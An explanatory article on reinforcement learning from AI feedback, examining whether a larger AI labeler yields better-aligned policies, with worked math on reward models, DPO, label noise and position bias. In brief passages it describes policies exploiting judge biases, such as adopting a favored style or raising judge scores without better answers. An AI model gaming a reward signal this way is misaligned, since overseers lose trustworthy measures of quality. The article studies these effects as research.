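# Why the size of an AI feedback provider may matter little for alignment training

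## How an AI labeler's judgments reach the model being trained

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using a second AI model's judgments about which of two answers is better. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people make the comparisons. Both kinds of feedback come late in training, after a developer has trained the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and then fine-tuned it on good example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this last step exists because example answers are expensive to collect and because, for qualities like safety or tone, there is rarely one correct answer to write down. People often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

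Since Anthropic introduced AI feedback with its Constitutional AI method in 2022, developers have often used a model instead of people to compare responses, largely because it is cheap. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that an AI label costs about $0.06 and a human label $0.67 for the same task, at 2023 prices. The AI price depends on the model, and their results cast doubt on whether a large one is worth the cost. Labels from a large Google model agreed with human choices on 78.0% of pairs and labels from a much smaller one on only 62.7%, yet the models trained with those labels beat a common baseline 71% and 68% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

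The policy is the language model being trained. An AI labeler is a model that produces training data by choosing the better of two answers. A judge is any model that evaluates answers, whether it labels data in advance or scores answers during training.

### From a pair of answers to a label

In one example from Lee and colleagues, a Reddit user has adopted kittens that caught a parasite in the agency's foster home and asks whether the agency owes a refund, given its disclaimer about vet bills. Summary 1 of the post includes the disclaimer, the diagnosis of Giardia two days after the adoption, and the question about the fee. Summary 2 covers only the parasite and the user's wish for reimbursement. Once a labeler marks one summary as chosen and the other as rejected, the two form a preference pair.

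The labeler's prompt contains definitions of four criteria (coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality), the post, both summaries and a request for an explanation. In the kitten example, the labeler wrote that Summary 1 was better and that Summary 2 was less coherent and covered less. The researchers then added this explanation and the words "Preferred Summary=" to the end of the prompt, and read off the labeler's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token. Because labelers tend to favor answers in a particular position, the researchers ran every pair twice with the order swapped and averaged the results.

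Suppose, as an invented example, that the labeler prefers Summary 1 with a probability of 0.8 when the summaries are presented in one order and 0.6 in the other. The average, 0.7, is a soft label. A hard label records only the choice, "Summary 1". Label entropy measures how uncertain a soft label is. It is 0 bits when the labeler is certain, 1 bit when the odds are even, and about 0.88 bits for a label of 0.7. To compute label accuracy, researchers convert each soft label to a hard one and count how often it matches a reference, usually a human's choice.

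How a labeler's mistakes affect training depends on whether they are random or systematic. When Lee and colleagues let the labeler write its explanation with more randomness, it favored Summary 2 and credited it with mentioning Giardia, which only Summary 1 does. If such errors fall on good and bad summaries alike, they are random and largely cancel over many pairs. A labeler that reliably picks the longer summary makes a systematic error. Its mistakes all favor length, so training on more pairs reinforces the error.

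### From labels to a reward model

In the original form of the method, the labels train a reward model, which gives any single answer a score. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and the left side is the probability that $y_1$ is preferred. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If $y_1$ scores 0.85 higher than $y_2$, it has a 70% chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 5 and 4.15 or −1 and −1.85.

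Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded verdicts become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pairs, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This version of the loss uses hard labels, so widening the preferred response's lead in score always lowers it. With a soft label $p$ and a score difference $\Delta$, the loss for one pair becomes $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. For a label of 0.7, the best difference is about 0.85, and a larger one raises the loss.

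Training on another model's probabilities is an old idea. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used the term distillation for training a small student model to reproduce a large teacher's outputs. The teacher's probabilities contain information that the correct answer alone does not. For example, a teacher might give a picture of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot. On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues argued that a student learns more from each example when the teacher's probabilities have higher entropy.

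As Lee and colleagues note, training a reward model on AI labels is also a form of distillation, with the labeler as teacher and the reward model as student. But the student gets much less information, because it is trained only on the labeler's verdicts and not on its writing. For each pair of answers, a soft label is a single number and a hard label is one bit. The summarization dataset in their experiments has about 92,000 pairs, so a full set of hard labels would fit in 11.5 kilobytes, whatever the labeler's size. Two labelers can lead to different policies only through the pairs on which their labels differ.

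### From the reward model to the policy, or straight there

Next comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes new summaries, of other posts, and the reward model scores them. Updates make high-scoring summaries more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. By now the kitten summaries have done their work: the verdict on them counts only through what it taught the reward model about summaries that leave things out. The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

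$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. A larger $\beta$ penalizes that movement more. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it trained on, and without the penalty the policy may keep giving the same high-scoring answer. Researchers call it overoptimization when training against an imperfect judge continues to the point where the judge's score rises but true quality falls.

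The same paper showed how to skip the reward model. The best policy for the objective above has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts one answer's score from the other's. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

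$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In the kitten example, a DPO update makes Summary 1 more probable and Summary 2 less probable. The update is largest when the policy currently ranks them in the wrong order. DPO generates no new summaries, so the policy learns only from those already in the dataset.

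Standard DPO also discards the labeler's confidence, since probabilities of 0.7 and 0.99 both become "Summary 1". *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) restores it by weighting each pair from 0, when the labeler is evenly split, to 1, when it is certain. The kitten pair would get a weight of 0.4 under this formula.

### What "a bigger labeler" can mean

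In the plainest sense, a larger labeler is one with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Researchers often use parameter count as a stand-in for general capability, which works reasonably well within one family of models from one year but fails across years. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) introduced a measure of ability per parameter and found it rising over time. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that ability per parameter on reasoning benchmarks doubles about every 3.5 months, while factual knowledge per parameter showed no detectable gain across 100 open-weight models. A recent small labeler may therefore reason better than an older large one but know fewer facts. The missing facts would matter more for checking a medical answer than for comparing two summaries.

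Training for the labeling task is a separate matter, and so is reasoning before the verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, varied both while holding the labeler at 8 billion parameters, and measured how often its choices matched those of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b:

| The same 8-billion-parameter model | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
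| --- | --- | --- |
| Off the shelf | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| After training on the task | 90.0% | 94.8% |

That is a gain of 15 points with no added parameters. Some of it is probably specific to the setup, because the training labels also came from gpt-oss-120b, and the smaller model may have learned that model's particular preferences. The amount of reasoning mattered too. In a related test where judges scored single answers, versions of the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning scored 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 for agreement with the large model, where 100 is perfect.

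Even the choice of training method can matter more than size. Afzali and colleagues used human choices to train two small models (125 million and 500 million parameters) as labelers. Average accuracy was 53.8%, barely better than chance, when they trained the labelers with DPO, and 64.8% when they used the reward model's loss. An experiment that compares a small labeler trained for the task with a large off-the-shelf one therefore changes at least size and training, so a tie is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

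### Three ways size could fail to matter

A larger labeler may produce labels that are hardly better. When Afzali and colleagues trained labelers from a single model family in the same way, accuracy against human choices rose only from 62.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% at 7 billion. They suggest this is because picking one of two answers is fairly simple. Noise in the human choices is another likely cause, since no labeler can reliably predict a choice that a second person would have made differently. In a case like this, the large labeler has little advantage to pass on, so there is little need to look to later stages of training to explain why its size hardly matters.

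Alternatively, a larger labeler may produce better labels, but the improvement may be lost before it reaches the policy. The reward model accuracies that Lee and colleagues report look like a partial loss of this improvement. Their large and small labelers differed in accuracy by 15 points, but the reward models trained on those labels scored 74.2% and 66.4%, a difference of about 8 points. The reward model trained on the small labeler's labels was more accurate than the labeler itself, as one would expect if many of the labeler's errors were random. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured label accuracy only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident, and reward model accuracy on a separate held-out set.

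More can go missing after that point. The two answers in a pair may be so close in quality that even a correct label teaches little, or the reward model may give nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. Accuracy on a fixed test set does not reveal such problems. Liu and colleagues trained two judges of 4 billion parameters whose agreement with gpt-oss-120b was almost the same, 85.9 and 85.1. One had learned from the large model's written reasoning and the other only from its scores. Policies trained against the first kept climbing in the large model's estimation, and policies trained against the second did not. (The high scores did not come from better answers, but nothing in the two agreement figures would have predicted the split.)

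The last possibility is that the policy does improve but the evaluation cannot detect it. Every test has a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference it can reliably detect with its number of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that on HumanEval, a small coding benchmark, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05 if one ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers that figure, as does averaging over repeated answers. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers per question instead of one cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that three of five standard sample-size tools, when used with a common adjustment for shared questions, give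 only half the number of questions the comparison needs. If a better labeler raises the policy's score by three points, an evaluation with a minimum detectable effect of eight or eleven points will usually not detect the improvement.

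## Google's PaLM 2 experiment: much better labels, a slightly better model

Lee and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments mainly to find out whether AI feedback could replace human feedback. Labeler size was a side question. They used three sizes of PaLM 2, a family of Google language models: Large (L), Small (S) and Extra-Small (XS). The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a conversation, and answering harmlessly. For every task, the policy and the reward model both started from XS, and L was the usual labeler.

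AI feedback did about as well as human feedback. On summarization, human raters preferred the AI-feedback policy to a supervised baseline (XS fine-tuned only on example summaries) 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy to the same baseline 73% of the time. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. On helpfulness, the AI-feedback policy was preferred to the baseline 63% of the time and the human-feedback policy 64%. On harmlessness, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the baseline.

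The team then repeated the training for summarization only, using XS as the labeler so the labeler was no larger than the policy. Everything else stayed the same, including the averaging over both answer orders.

| Labeler | Label accuracy | Reward model accuracy | Policy's wins over baseline | Wins, corrected for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XS | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| S | 73.8% | – | – | – |
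| L | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |

Even the three-point difference in wins may be due to length. Preference training had made the summaries longer (164 characters on average with L's labels, 132 for the baseline), and raters may favor longer ones. So the researchers fitted a regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate the result for summaries of equal length. Both policies had a predicted win rate of 59%. The researchers acknowledge that this correction depends on the quality of the regression.

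### What a p-value of 0.07 leaves open

The three-point gap had a p-value of 0.07, meaning that if the two policies were equally good, about 7% of such evaluations would show a gap at least this large. That misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but it is not evidence that the policies are equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +6.2 points. A true gain of six points from the larger labeler fits the data as well as no gain at all.

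Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it accounts for chance in the raters' choices but not in training. The paper reports only one policy for each labeler. To pick each final policy, the team took four promising checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), asked a language model to compare their answers with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples. Another run could easily have produced a different result. Two figures in the paper hint at how much results can vary. The standard recipe, with L as labeler and the same prompt, beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main results and 67% in a later comparison, a larger difference than the one between L and XS.

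The paper does not report a direct contest between the two policies, which would have been more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 71% and 68% against the same opponent imply that the L-labeled policy would beat the XS-labeled one about 54% of the time. The researchers compared several other pairs of policies both directly and against the baseline. For two pairs trained only on AI feedback, the direct contests ended 59–41 and 60–40, where the baseline results implied 54–46 and 57–43. So the 71% and 68% may understate the difference somewhat, although direct contests did not show a wider gap for the pairs that included a policy trained on human feedback.

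### A two-point gain in accuracy that did show

One of those direct contests is the paper's own evidence that label accuracy matters. The researchers trained two policies on labels from L and changed only the prompt. A plain request to pick the better summary gave 76.1% label accuracy, while a prompt with detailed criteria and a request for reasoning gave 78.0%. Raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, a statistically significant result, or 55% after the length correction.

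This is hard to reconcile with the labeler-size result. If 1.9 points of label accuracy were enough to produce a 59–41 win, 15 points should have produced a much larger one. Stranger still, the reward model behind the better policy was the less accurate of the two (74.2% against 77.9%). Lee and colleagues warn that they compared only two policies and that firm conclusions need more experiments. Their significance test shows that raters preferred one of these policies to the other, but not that label accuracy was the reason, since two training runs on identical labels might also have differed. The near-tie between XS and L is weaker evidence for the same reason.

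Agreement with human choices was a poor predictor of policy quality elsewhere in the paper too. On summarization, the reward model trained on human labels scored 79.3%, five points above the one trained on L's labels, but the two policies tied. On helpful dialogue, the gap was eight points (76.0% against 67.8%), and the policies were again about level. Part of the gap arises because the same pool of people supplied both the human labels and the test choices. A reward model can score higher on such a test by learning that pool's quirks, which need not improve the policy.

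### The same small labeler, without a reward model

XS's feedback produced a better policy when the researchers removed the reward model. XS rated each summary individually from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability XS gave to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The resulting policy beat the baseline 74% of the time, against 68% for the policy trained with a reward model built from XS's feedback. When the two policies were compared directly, the one trained without a reward model won 60% of the time. Both differences were statistically significant. After the length correction, the figures were 65% against 59%, and 56% in the direct comparison.

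So changing how the team used the small labeler gained six points, compared with three for replacing it with the large one. The pairwise labels from XS evidently captured only part of the useful feedback it could provide.

It is less clear where the loss occurred. The researchers suggest that some of the labeler's judgment may be lost when a reward model has to imitate it. They also suggest that the reward model may become less accurate during training, because it learned from summaries written before reinforcement learning began and the policy's writing drifts away from those. A third possible cause is XS's severe position bias, which cannot arise when the labeler sees only one summary. The experiment does not separate the three. Direct scoring requires running the labeler on every summary the policy writes during training, which is why the team tried it only with XS.

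### The arithmetic of random mistakes

How much should a drop from 78.0% to 62.7% hurt? Suppose that every label is correct with probability $a$, whatever the pair. Count a vote for the better summary as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1. The average vote is then

$$a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$$

which is 0.56 for L and 0.254 for XS. The small labeler's signal is less than half as strong, but it points the same way. Noise in an average of $n$ votes shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so more votes can make up for a weaker signal. The number of XS labels needed to match each L label is about

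$$\left(\frac{0.56}{0.254}\right)^2 \approx 4.9$$

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same scaling for preference training. They analyze a version of DPO that corrects for a known rate $\varepsilon$ of randomly flipped labels, and prove that the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

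where $d$ is the number of policy parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Since $\varepsilon = 1 - a$, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is again $2a-1$. The result is an upper bound for a simplified kind of policy, so it supports the scaling and not any particular score.

The same factor appears when a grader marks single answers right or wrong during reinforcement learning. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning speed then depends on the share of good answers the grader accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. If the grader errs equally often on both, this difference is $2a-1$. In their model, any grader better than chance leads to the same final accuracy, and grading errors only delay it.

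Experiments mostly support this, within limits. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders, mainly in mathematics and code. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72% on a set of math problems when the grader's verdicts were flipped for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when the verdicts were clean. A different model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped. The review also found that random errors lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty, and the PaLM 2 experiment had both. The KL penalty probably has this effect because noisy labels teach the reward model smaller score differences while the penalty stays equally strong, so the policy moves less far from where it started.

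*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained with 25% of their labels randomly corrupted performed similarly to those trained on clean labels. With fully random labels, accuracy fell to about chance, as expected.

### Does the arithmetic fit the experiment?

XS labeled the same 92,000 pairs as L, so by this calculation its labels were as useful as about 19,000 of L's. This difference has only a modest effect on accuracy because reward models improve slowly with extra data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who collected the human choices in this dataset, found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that doubling the number of comparisons raised reward model accuracy by only about 1.1 points. A factor of 4.9 is 2.3 doublings, which corresponds to about 2.5 points of accuracy.

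The actual gap between the two reward models was 7.8 points, so random mistakes would account for about a third of it. The comparison is rough because the 1.1-point figure comes from human labels and a different family of models. Still, the mismatch is large enough to suggest that many of XS's mistakes followed a pattern, which its reward model then learned.

The calculation also rests on human choices that are themselves noisy. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that their hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 73–77% of pairs. Fortunately, this affects the two labelers equally. If the human choice is right with probability $h$, and its errors are independent of the AI's, then the measured agreement $m$ satisfies

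$$2m - 1 = (2a-1)(2h-1)$$

The factor $2h-1$ cancels when L's signal is divided by XS's, so the ratio of 4.9 doesn't change. But the true accuracies would be higher than the measured ones. If the human choices were right 90% of the time (an invented figure), L's labels would be about 85% accurate and XS's about 66%.

A bigger worry is that the label accuracies were measured only on pairs where the human rater was confident (a rating of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale), while training used all the pairs. Both labelers probably agree with people less often on the rest, and nobody knows the ratio of their signals there.

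But mistakes on close pairs do less damage. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out that under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference between the two true scores, which is nearly zero for a close pair. They simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts 60% of the time and differed only in where their errors fell. The judges that erred on lopsided pairs recovered the human ranking much less well. Two equally accurate labelers can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are, and a less accurate labeler may be nearly as useful as a more accurate one if its errors are mostly on close pairs.

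### Mistakes that more labels cannot fix

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is good. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword or the format.

Asking a labeler the same question repeatedly is a poor test of whether its mistakes will cancel across different pairs. Lee and colleagues had L write several explanations for each pair and averaged the verdicts. Going from 4 explanations to 16 changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points, so L kept making the same mistakes on the same pairs. Those mistakes could still cancel across thousands of different pairs if they have nothing in common. By contrast, when Stiennon and colleagues took the majority verdict of three human labelers, agreement with the researchers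 rose from 72% to 77%.

Position bias is the clearest example of a shared pattern that averaging does not remove. Lee and colleagues showed the labeler each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position both times, and so a different summary. L did this on 18% of pairs, S on 21% and XS on 56%. When XS did it, it chose the second position 99% of the time, while L usually chose the first.

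Suppose a developer shows XS each pair only once, always with an older model's summary first and a newer model's second. XS would pick the newer model's summary in about 55% of pairs, regardless of what the summaries contained. Labeling ten times as many pairs would only measure that 55% more precisely. The reward model scores one summary at a time, so it receives no information about position. It would learn to reward whatever distinguishes the newer model's summaries, perhaps their length.

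Putting the summaries in random order breaks this link and turns the bias into random noise. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, is better still. The bias favors a different summary in each order, so averaging moves the soft label closer to even odds.

This may explain much of the puzzle. Suppose XS's averaged labels were no better than coin flips on the 56% of pairs where it stuck to a position. To reach 62.7% overall, it must have been right on about 79% of the other pairs, where its verdict depended on the summaries. The same calculation gives 84% for L, so XS would have been nearly as good as L on such pairs. If XS's soft labels were close to 50/50 on the pairs where it stuck to a position, they added little noise, and matching L would take about 2.6 times as many labels instead of 4.9. This estimate is rough because some of those averaged labels were surely lopsided,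 and the pairs on which a labeler holds to its verdict are probably the easier ones.

Brocai and Becker found something similar in newer models. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to compare pairs of student essays, showing each pair in both orders. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the same essay both times for 34% of pairs, and the 12-billion-parameter model did so for 84%. The gap was much smaller when their choices were turned into rankings, which correlated with human scores at 0.67 for the smaller model and 0.74 for the larger. Size mattered more on a second set of texts, which teachers had compared for readability, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.83.

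Swapping the order of the summaries corrects only position bias, because a preference for length or a confident tone applies in either position. Human labels can lead to a similar bias. Stiennon and colleagues found that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model for summaries preferred an improved version that was also shorter only 62.6% of the time, while people did so 76.4% of the time. Even a small bias can matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a shift in the probability of preferring one answer from 0.50 to 0.53, which nobody would notice on a single pair. If the shift always favors the same style, the reward model learns to add about 0.12 to the score of every answer in that style, and more data only makes that bonus more exact. The policy can then learn to use that style to get a higher score.

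Consulting several models may not help much, because they make many of the same mistakes. According to one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Model size is now an unreliable guide to position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on a scale where 0 means no preference for either position and 0.5 means always choosing the same one. The worst was a small model, Qwen 3 8B, at 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no bias at 0.002. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.013. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model failed to reverse its verdict on 76% of swapped pairs, compared with 44% for a newer Qwen 3 model half that size.

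Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little of it (0.041) on the general questions that Norman and colleagues used. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order of the summaries, and in 794 of them Haiku chose whichever summary came second. PaLM 2 XS's 56% is therefore a poor guide to how a small labeler would behave today, especially one trained for the task.

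## A 125-million-parameter labeler compared with GPT-4

PaLM 2 XS labeled summaries from a prompt alone. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) instead trained a far smaller model to label responses. They used OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter open model that Meta released in 2022. Policies trained on its labels did about as well as policies trained on human labels, and one scored higher than a policy trained on GPT-4's labels.

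The data came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection in which crowd workers compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. After dropping long examples, the researchers had about 100,000 training pairs, which they split in half. They trained the labeler on the human choices in one half, then used it to label the other half without access to the human choices. They trained the policy on those new labels, first by having it imitate the chosen answers and then through DPO. For comparison, they trained another policy of the same size on the same pairs with the human choices. The method still needs human labels, but the labeler lets them cover more pairs.

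### Reading a label off two copies of a model

The labeler never writes a verdict. Tao and Li fine-tuned it on chosen answers, saved a copy, and then trained it further with DPO. Because DPO equates an answer's score with the change in its probability, the trained labeler has an implicit reward for any answer:

$$r_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the trained labeler, $\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the saved copy, and $\beta$ was 0.1. To label a pair, one runs both answers through both models and chooses the answer with the higher reward.

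Suppose DPO raised the log-probability of answer A from −60 to −52 and of answer B from −40 to −38. The rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, so A gets the label, although the labeler still assigns B a much higher probability. Subtracting the saved copy's log-probability removes the advantage that short or common text has in raw probability. Scoring each answer separately also rules out position bias.

An ordinary reward model of the same size was just as effective when used as the labeler. The resulting policy scored 4.86, compared with 4.84 using the implicit reward.

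### Four labelers, one policy

The paper calls these scores gold reward. Each is the average score that a separate reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, gives a policy's answers to test prompts. OPT-1.3B, the policy in the main comparison, started at about 2.2. The team trained it on labels from four AI labelers. Three had learned from the human choices, while GPT-4 received only a prompt.

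| Source of labels | Trained on the human choices? | Policy's gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | Yes | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | No | 4.52 |
| Crowd workers | – | 4.63 |

Increasing the labeler's size from 125 million parameters to 8 billion, a factor of 64, gained 0.07 points, which is well within the noise. When Tao and Li repeated the comparison between OPT-125M and human labels on five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14 (standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.37). The largest difference in the table is 0.39. The labelers in the table all labeled the same pairs, so they share some of this variation, and the comparison between them is probably a little more precise than these figures suggest.

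Other results in the paper also suggest that a few tenths of a point mean little. With human labels, the policy scored 4.63 after training on half the dataset and 4.37 after training on fifteen-sixteenths of it, even though more human-labeled data is unlikely to make a policy worse. Two other tiny labelers, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M, led to scores of 4.55 and 4.87. So three labelers of nearly the same size spanned 0.32 points, the same as the gap between OPT-125M and GPT-4. If the team had chosen GPT-Neo as its main labeler, the paper's main result would have been a tie with GPT-4.

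The size of the policy mattered much more than the size of the labeler. With OPT-125M as the labeler, gold reward rose from 4.84 for a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to 6.91 for a 13-billion-parameter policy, which is about a hundred times the labeler's size.

All seven policies in the chatbot experiments also scored higher when trained on OPT-125M's labels than on human labels, by 0.20 to 0.71 points. These seven results are not independent, since every policy learned from the same labeler. But the result held on the Reddit summaries too, where the smallest policy scored 3.29 with OPT-125M's labels and 2.71 with human ones.

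### Why so many disagreements cost so little

OPT-125M agreed with the crowd workers on 60.6% of pairs, even less than XS did with its human raters. If the errors were random, its signal would be $2a-1 = 0.21$ times as strong as that of the human labels.

They were far from random. Tao and Li used the gold reward model to score both answers in each pair, which gives an estimate of the quality gap, meaning how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one. Where the labeler and the crowd workers agreed, the chosen answer scored 2.27 points higher on average. Where they disagreed, the human choice scored only 0.36 higher. The average quality gap under the small labeler's verdicts is therefore

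$$0.606 \times 2.27 - 0.394 \times 0.36 \approx 1.23$$

With human labels, the sign changes from minus to plus, and the gap is 1.52 points. The 125-million-parameter labeler kept 81% of that gap. A labeler making random errors at the same rate would have kept 21%, or 0.32 points.

Tao and Li also trained policies on several subsets of the labels, and on human labels that they had corrupted at random. (The quality gaps in the two rows with randomly chosen errors are calculated from the human labels' 1.52.)

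| Training pairs and labels | Match with human choices | Average quality gap | Policy's gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs, human labels | 100% | 1.52 | 4.63 |
| All pairs, OPT-125M's labels | 60.6% | 1.23 | 4.84 |
| All pairs, human labels with random errors | 60.6% | 0.32 | 3.91 |
| Only pairs where OPT-125M agreed with people | 100% | 2.27 | 4.78 |
| Only pairs where it disagreed, with its labels | 0% | −0.36 | 4.01 |
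| A random 39.4% of pairs, human labels reversed | 0% | −1.52 | 1.53 |

The second and third rows have the same label accuracy, but their policies differ by 0.93 points, more than twice the largest difference between labelers. An error on a near-tie does little harm because a policy that learns to favor the slightly worse of two similar answers still gives a similar answer. Random errors also fall on pairs where one answer is plainly bad, and the policy then learns to imitate the bad answer. Removing OPT-125M's disagreements did not improve the policy (4.78 against 4.84), although it also left fewer pairs to train on.

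The policy trained only on labels that contradict a person's scored 4.01, which is 1.79 points above its untrained score. Much of this gain probably comes from the imitation step before DPO. The chosen answers averaged 5.17, more than double the untrained policy's score, so copying them would help even if the rejected answers were slightly better. DPO then trained the policy to prefer the worse answers, but the gap between chosen and rejected answers was only 0.36, so the harm was small. Reversing human labels on random pairs did much more harm and left the policy below its untrained score. The gains over the untrained model therefore overstate what the labels contributed.

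### Near-ties and human mistakes

An average gap of 0.36 among the disagreements could come from near-ties or from large gaps in both directions that cancel out, and the paper's examples include both kinds. For a question about how a pacemaker works, the dataset contains two sound explanations with gold rewards of 11.99 and 11.76, so it hardly matters which one a labeler picks. For a question about which vegetables are healthiest, one answer names kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage (6.82), while the other only asks whether the user means nutrients (3.25). The crowd worker chose the second answer, but most readers would probably agree with OPT-125M, which chose the first.

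The small labeler picked the better answer in 44.3% of disagreements, according to the gold model's scores. Human labels were therefore more accurate overall by only $0.394 \times (55.7 - 44.3) \approx 4.5$ percentage points, a much smaller gap than the 60.6% agreement rate suggests.

Tao and Li checked for near-ties more directly by asking GPT-4 ten times which answer was better in each of 200 pairs, 100 where the labeler and human agreed and 100 where they disagreed. They measured consistency as the share of the ten verdicts that went to the more frequent choice. It averaged 0.84 on the agreed pairs and 0.66 on the disputed ones. Ten coin flips would average about 0.62, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on the disputed pairs.

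This is decent evidence that most of the disputed pairs were close, at least by GPT-4's judgment. But whether a pair is close depends on the judge. A 125-million-parameter labeler, a reward model and GPT-4 may all rate two medical answers as equally good even though one contains a dangerous dose. This analysis would treat an error on that pair as minor, because nothing in it could detect the harm.

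### What the comparison with GPT-4 leaves open

GPT-4 was larger than the other labelers, but it also had never seen the crowd workers' choices. The small labelers had learned from about 50,000 of those choices what these particular people tended to prefer. A prompt asking for the better answer conveys much less about those preferences. Tao and Li reasonably interpret the result as task-specific training beating prompting, but it provides little evidence about the effect of size. Testing that would require GPT-4 trained on the same pairs, or Llama-3-8B working from a prompt, and the experiment includes neither.

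Comparing the three trained labelers is a cleaner test, and their nearly equal results are the paper's best evidence that size mattered little. But Llama-3-8B comes from a different model family and a later year, so only OPT-125M and OPT-1.3B differ in size alone.

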